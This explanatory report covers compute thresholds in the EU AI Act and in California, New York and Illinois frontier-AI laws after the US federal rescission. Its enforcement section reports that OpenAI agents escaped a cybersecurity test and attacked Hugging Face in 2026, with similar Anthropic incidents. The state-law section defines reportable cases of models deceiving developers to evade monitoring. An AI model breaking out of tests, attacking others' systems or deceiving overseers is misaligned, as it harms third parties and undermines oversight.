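# Training-compute thresholds in EU and US state law after the 2025 federal rescission

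## Compute thresholds and the federal reporting rule withdrawn in 2025

Several laws now use the amount of arithmetic needed to train an AI model to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. The US federal government adopted a 10^26 threshold before either state did, in an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

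### Operations, training compute and thresholds

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, a digital version of scientific notation in which a whole number is scaled by a power of a fixed base. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of such numbers. FLOP here always means a count of operations, while speed is written as FLOP per second.

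Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to do this. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies to a model or its developer.

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On that estimate, GPT-4 used twice the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a fifth of the US threshold of 10^26. The computing for a training run at the US threshold would cost roughly ten times as much as for one at the EU threshold.

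Lawmakers had two practical reasons to use training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, though researchers dispute how strong the relationship is. Developers also know a model's training compute at least roughly before release, and usually before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) of training text. By that rule, a planned model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

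### What section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report it.

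The definition of a dual-use foundation model turned on what the model could do. It had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and a high level of performance (or the potential for it after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A company planning a training run cannot know in advance whether its model will fit that description. So the order also told Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly, and it supplied numbers to use in the meantime:

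- for models in general, training compute above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- for models with primarily biological sequence data in their training, more than 10^23 operations;
- for computing clusters, a set of machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second between them and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Integer operations, which use only whole numbers, counted toward the threshold along with floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid it by changing the number format. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Models of DNA or protein sequences are typically far smaller than language models, and the general threshold would have missed them.

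The cluster threshold is a speed, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have known the location of clusters that could produce a reportable model within weeks, whether or not anyone had announced such a model.

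Developers had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first was their current and planned training activities, including the physical and digital security around them. The second was who owned and possessed the model weights, and how developers protected them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour, and any safety measures taken in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written guidance for such tests, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. These reporting duties did not let Commerce stop a training run or block a release.

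In the same section, Biden also used the 10^26 figure for foreign customers of American cloud providers. He told Commerce to propose regulations requiring providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined such models, the category covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the cluster threshold. He based this requirement on emergency powers over international commerce.

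The domestic reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The Act is an unusual basis for collecting safety-test results. In a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies were developing the most powerful models, whether those models were reliable, and whether a hostile actor could steal or disable them. The Act allows the president to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the industrial base can do, which is broad enough to cover a questionnaire to AI companies. But the president decides whether to use this power, and Congress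 never ordered anyone to collect these reports.

### The regulation Commerce proposed in September 2024

Commerce began collecting information without a regulation in place. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

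The proposal of 11 September 2024 would have turned that survey into a standing duty. Companies would have reported every quarter on the quarter just past and anything planned for the following six months. A company that dropped out of scope would have had to keep filing for close to two years, until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would have covered models above 10^26 operations, as before, and clusters with the same 10^20 operations per second but with networking of 300 gigabits per second or faster, up from 100. The higher networking threshold would have exempted fast clusters with slower internal links, which are less suited to large training runs.

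Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA policy database, still listed the text as not finalised, based on a copy from mid-November. Neither a final rule nor a formal notice of withdrawal appears to have followed, and the proposal seems to have lapsed once the order behind it was rescinded. In practice, the federal reporting rule amounted to one known survey and an unfinished regulation.

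### The withdrawal, from January 2025 to November 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, which the Federal Register published eight days later as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Section 2 revokes 78 earlier orders and memoranda, and lists Executive Order 14110 in a single line as item (ggg). The order's opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, but contains no argument about AI or compute.

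Revoking Biden's order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under it, so Trump told two of his policy councils to review all such actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. In March 2025 the White House also formally notified the Speaker of the House of the revocation, because Biden's order had amended an older declaration of emergency over foreign cyberattacks. That emergency, which was the legal basis for the cloud-provider provisions, stayed in effect, but the revocation ended the instruction to write reporting rules for those providers.

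A second 10^26-operation threshold survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110 that day because it was in a rule that BIS had issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had published this rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. Most of it dealt with exports of advanced chips, but its abstract in the Federal Register also announced a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the control imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of such models if their training had used 10^26 operations or more. This was stricter than a reporting requirement, because a company needed permission before sending the weights abroad.

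Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the rule two days earlier in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and issue a replacement later.

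That regulation took eighteen months. In the meantime, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined the announcement's legal effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, records Commerce's concession that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking removed it. A licence requirement at 10^26 operations was therefore legally in force for a year, but Commerce did not enforce it. GAO also found two versions of the press release, one in which Commerce "announced" the rescission and one in which it "initiated" it. GAO concluded that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, but that the blanket refusal to enforce was final and was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to both houses of Congress before it took effect.

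The promised replacement was slow to arrive. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft rule on global chip exports. Commerce had said the week before that it would not return to the Diffusion framework (Maggie Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits for global AI chip exports*).

The formal removal came on 19 November 2026 in an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication while the agency still accepts comments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule deletes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights, but keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older control on foreign-made chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also treats it as a formal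 rescission. Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) adds that BIS removed the definition of "model weights" from the export regulations. The new rule does have a numerical threshold, but it measures the processing capacity of chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, not the number of operations used to train a particular model.

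Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary federal review of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies may give the government access to a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capabilities, rather than a compute threshold, determines which models qualify. The test directly measures what compute was meant to approximate, but officials need a working model before they can tell whether it is covered.

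### Who can undo an order, a regulation or a statute

Biden's reporting rule was a president's instruction to his own officials. Congress had authorized the president to ask for information but did not require him to, so the next president could end the requests with a signature and without giving a reason. Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness because Trump or a successor can revoke it just as quickly.

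The Diffusion Rule was somewhat harder to remove. Congress gave the president authority over exports and directed him to exercise it mainly through Commerce, which used it to issue the rule as a published regulation. Repealing the rule took another published regulation, but no vote in Congress. The eighteen-month delay offered only weak protection, however, because Commerce was responsible for both repealing the rule and enforcing it, and it stopped enforcing it at once.

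A US president cannot repeal a state law and would need a valid federal law to displace it. A governor cannot remove a statutory threshold by order either. Once the California or New York legislature has written 10^26 into law, the legislature has to amend or repeal it. Officials may still enforce it weakly, as the Diffusion Rule shows, but the duty remains law and a successor can enforce it. The EU's AI Act is a regulation in the European sense, a directly binding law that the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments adopt together. Changing it takes both of them, except where they have empowered the European Commission to amend particular details by a delegated act.

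The EU act was already in force when Trump revoked the federal order. California and New York later became the first states to put the 10^26 threshold into statute.

| Law | Compute threshold | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | 10^25 FLOP | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | 10^26 operations | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
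| New York, Senate Bill 6953-B (RAISE Act), with later amendments | 10^26 operations | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

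## The EU presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

The EU applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Any company that places such a model on the EU market (a "provider" in the Act) must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the large-scale harm those models could do. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as carrying systemic risk.

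### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Under Article 51(1), a model has systemic-risk status if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also has that status if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

High-impact capabilities are hard to establish directly. The Act calls for evaluating them with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, and leaves the Commission to specify those tools by delegated act. Even without such an evaluation, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

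The European Commission explained how it reads these articles in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

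Under the presumption, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to show that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. For a model below that threshold, the Commission has to show that the classification applies.

The threshold is fixed until amended, but the high-impact capabilities it is meant to indicate are defined relative to the best models of the day. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have matched the best models in 2023 and fallen well behind by 2026, but its provider would still have to notify the Commission and argue for an exception.

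### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models in its negotiating position of June 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that codes of conduct should replace binding duties on these models. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Their compromise put light duties on every general-purpose model and heavier ones on a few, so it needed a rule for deciding which models would face the heavier duties.

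The EU's negotiators set the threshold at a tenth of the 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order, which was then less than six weeks old. When the Commission explained the agreement that December, it said the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, which it listed as OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Outside estimates put both models above the EU threshold but below 10^26, with the largest Gemini model at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4 lower.

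In the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the legislators called compute one of several relevant approximations for capability and 10^25 an "initial threshold" that would need adjusting. They did not present the number as a measure of danger, and they gave the Commission the power to adjust it.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or, if earlier, after it becomes known that the model will cross it. The legislators assumed that a provider would usually know before training ended, because developers reserve computing capacity in advance.

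The European Commission's guidelines go further and ask providers to estimate cumulative compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main run on a broad body of data that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts at that point. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have to notify the Commission before any training began.

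If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in development or use. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and owes no notification. Six months later, it decides to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for further training. This will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of when it can foresee that total.

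The notification can be short, but it should give the provider's compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The Commission therefore starts from the provider's own figure. If a provider does not notify, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of the model, and can fine the provider for the missed notification. The extra duties apply from the day the model met the condition for systemic-risk status, so failing to notify does not lawfully delay them.

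### Arguing against the presumption

A provider can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification. Article 52(2) sets a demanding standard. The provider must demonstrate that, although its model meets the requirement, it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mid-range model in 2026 might show that competitors' best models far outperform it. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The European Commission wants benchmark results as evidence. If training has not finished, it wants forecasts of those results, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to send details of the model's architecture, size,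 training data and expected use of tools. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case than one at ten times that amount.

A provider might instead concede that its model has the capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk. The Commission leaves little room for this argument and does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon still carries systemic risk even if its developer has trained it to refuse such requests, though the refusals count toward the provider's duty to reduce risk. A provider with only a handful of customers might still be able to argue that its model lacks the significant impact on the EU market that the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. The guidelines contain no example of such an argument succeeding.

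The law firm DLA Piper points out that it can be hard to prove that a model has not developed emergent abilities and will not do so later. This is hardest for a provider that notifies before training, because its only evidence is forecasts. A provider that waits for test results has better evidence but will probably have missed the two-week deadline. DLA Piper also notes that the criteria are qualitative and give the Commission broad discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

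Submitting arguments does not suspend the extra duties. Article 52 as adopted sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so even a provider whose arguments are eventually accepted may have to comply for some time. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. A rejection confirms the model's status from the day it met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, with no retroactive effect.

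The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, for example because further training greatly improves the model, or if the information it gave proves seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

### What systemic-risk status requires

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to every general-purpose model. A provider must:

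- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies must begin evaluating a model before it first goes on the market, and the law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), interprets the Act as allowing either internal or independent external testing. Companies can use a voluntary code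 of practice, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance.

The change is larger for developers who release their models under a free and open-source licence. Unless a model has systemic-risk status, they need not keep technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies building on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Once a model has that status, they lose all three exemptions and must also meet the four duties in Article 55.

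### Designation below the threshold

A developer that matched the world's best models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the European Commission, even though its model would in principle have high-impact capabilities and so meet the condition in Article 51(1). The Commission accepts in its guidelines that, without a delegated act setting other tests, only the compute threshold and the Commission's rule for heavily modified versions of systemic-risk models trigger a notification. The Commission would therefore have to find the model itself and designate it.

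Annex XIII lists training compute as one of several factors the European Commission should consider, along with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the model's results in evaluations, and its reach. A model is presumed to have reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission also looks at the number of individual users. The Commission can weigh how autonomously a model works and which tools it can operate, and has said in answers to common questions that these factors could be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Such agents can carry out long tasks by running software or using websites, and developers can extend those abilities without a proportional increase in training compute.

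The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 independent experts, and the Commission has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission needs such sources because providers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from keeping the technical documentation that the AI Office can request from most other providers. An efficient open-source model could be widely available before the Commission had any formal documentation of its capabilities.

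The extra duties for a model designated this way begin when the Commission informs its provider. After six months the provider may request a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The guidelines describe this reassessment only for designated models. A provider whose model crossed 10^25 FLOP can argue against the classification at notification, but the Commission does not explain how the model would lose its status if newer models later far surpassed it. The Commission can therefore use designation to cover efficient models that fall below the threshold, but it has no equally clear way to remove the status from an outdated model that crossed it.

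### Enforcement since August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until a year later. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, remembers supervision in that first year as very cooperative. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. That grace period covers GPT-4 and the first Gemini models, around which negotiators set the threshold.

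Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. The procedures for the stronger powers took longer to prepare. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission consulted in 2026 on a draft regulation covering how it would involve independent experts in model evaluations and what safeguards companies would have before a fine.

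The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely for the letters themselves because 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Another covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

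Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. The AI Office must therefore have had a working view of which providers belonged in that group. Outsiders could not tell how many providers had notified the office or whether any had contested their status.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic soon posed a harder test of the systemic-risk duties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in tests of its own models. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that the Commission had opened an investigation of both companies, but in November Virkkunen described a more preliminary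 step. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission always starts with requests for information and that formal investigations could follow.

Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, while it was still analysing the replies to its earlier requests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen thought that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed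 their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

After the incidents, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, a legal question that the compute threshold does not settle. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

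That position goes beyond the text of the Act, which has no express exception for escapes. An unauthorised attack on another company's servers also looks unlike the commercial supply that normally counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission has a better argument in its guidelines, which already treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells to others. The dispute matters less for models that a company had released in the EU before the test. But a company can be required to notify the Commission before it has trained a model, while the force of its safety duties before release can still be challenged.

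By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Article 52 or any decision on a rebuttal. Article 52 also requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public. In 2026 the Commission did designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports. That decision did not depend on the training compute of the models behind ChatGPT.

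Without a public list or published decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission knows about every model above 10^25 FLOP, or whether the presumption has ever proved wrong. In November three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to check those declarations, including the compute figures. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

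## The 10^26 trigger in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at ten times the EU's and add a test of the developer's size. Training that uses more than 10^26 operations makes a model a "frontier model" and its developer a "frontier developer". If a frontier developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Unlike the EU, these states do not let a developer argue that its model performs too poorly to be covered, or let officials designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

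### From frontier model to large frontier developer

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) added definitions of foundation and frontier models in 2025, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general outputs and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It is a frontier model if its training, including the developer's later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

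The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes in discussing the Illinois version. But the states did not copy the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. A company could train a protein model with 10^25 operations, 100 times the order's reporting threshold for such models, and remain outside all three laws.

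California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has trained "or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A company that starts a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. From then on, it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to tell the state about the run. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the EU's two-week notification.

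Revenue matters only for companies that have met the compute test. A software company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under these laws if its largest training run used 6 × 10^25 operations. A start-up with $40 million in revenue becomes a frontier developer if it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer only if another company controls it and their combined revenue exceeds $500 million.

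New York now uses the same definitions in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it can apply to companies based elsewhere. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, a public-private computing consortium.

### What each tier owes

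California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The table also includes duties under New York's and Illinois's laws, which do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Who owes it | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
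| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Warn an appropriate authority of imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
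| Protect whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No section on this | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Add risk assessments and their results to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Yes, in confidence | Normally every three months, in confidence | Normally every three months, in confidence |
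| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large frontier developers | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The basic transparency report requires little information. Under the amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, the report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer does not have to state how much compute it used. It can put all the required information in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

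Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They base these assessments on a "frontier AI framework", a public document that explains how the company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does if so, and how it protects unreleased model weights and handles incidents. The requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical in California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

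Each company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and the state can penalise it for not following them. None of the three states sets a level of risk above which a company must stop. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

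Developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. They must also report actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The only incident they must report even if it harms no one is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have to report a similar attack only if the agents had also deceived the company in this way.

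The basic tier gives officials little information about models that a company uses only internally. A frontier developer must provide a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others for purposes beyond developing or evaluating it. Only large frontier developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. In California, these summaries replaced a public disclosure requirement in an earlier draft of the bill, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

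### Penalties apply only to large frontier developers

Section 22757.15, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. New York penalizes the same violations, with a maximum of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Illinois sets the same maximums as New York and also penalizes failure to obtain an audit.

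None of these penalties applies to a frontier developer below the revenue threshold. In New York, our start-up with $40 million in revenue would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the attorney general could not seek a RAISE Act penalty if it failed to. All three states therefore regulate small frontier developers but have little means of making them comply unless another statute also applies.

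The penalties are also small for the companies that face them. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. New York could recover at most $3 million from the same company for a single repeat violation, although it could seek a separate penalty for each violation. A public finding that a company broke its own safety framework might cost it more in lost customers than the penalty would.

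New York and Illinois have another penalty for large frontier developers that fail to file a disclosure statement. After notice and a hearing, the state agency can charge $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the agency's costs. The daily charge comes to $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's revenue. In New York, a missing disclosure statement may also count as a failure to transmit a required document, which would let the attorney general seek the larger penalties.

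The daily penalty has a drafting flaw. It applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, but the act defines "large frontier developer" and not "large frontier model." The undefined term remains in the codified version, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and the Illinois bill repeats it. It presumably means a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, because the duty to file applies only to such developers.

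### What compute does in the final New York law

Compute is still the first condition in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Law firms began publishing summaries of the final version before it was enacted, and these disagree about whether compute still matters.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that, under the 2025 text, a frontier model needed more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A model could also qualify through distillation, meaning training on a larger model's outputs to gain similar capabilities, if that cost more than $5 million. To be a "large developer", a company had to have spent over $100 million in total on training compute for frontier models.

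Another summary on Mondaq, written before the amendment, correctly predicted that a $500 million revenue test would replace the cost thresholds for developers, but it still listed the $100 million cost test and distillation in the definition of a frontier model. Other accounts omit the compute test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* defines the companies covered as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include most large companies, even those that have never trained a model.

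The amending bill, Senate Bill 8828, replaces the article that the 2025 act added to the General Business Law. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The new definition has no minimum cost and no separate route for distilled models. The bill classifies developers as large by revenue instead of cost, but leaves the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

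The amendment also extended the law to smaller companies. The 2025 text, as Mondaq describes it, placed duties only on large developers, while the amended text applies the basic duties to every frontier developer. The law became narrower for distilled models. A model distilled for $10 million with 10^25 operations could have qualified as a frontier model under the 2025 text, but it does not under the amended one.

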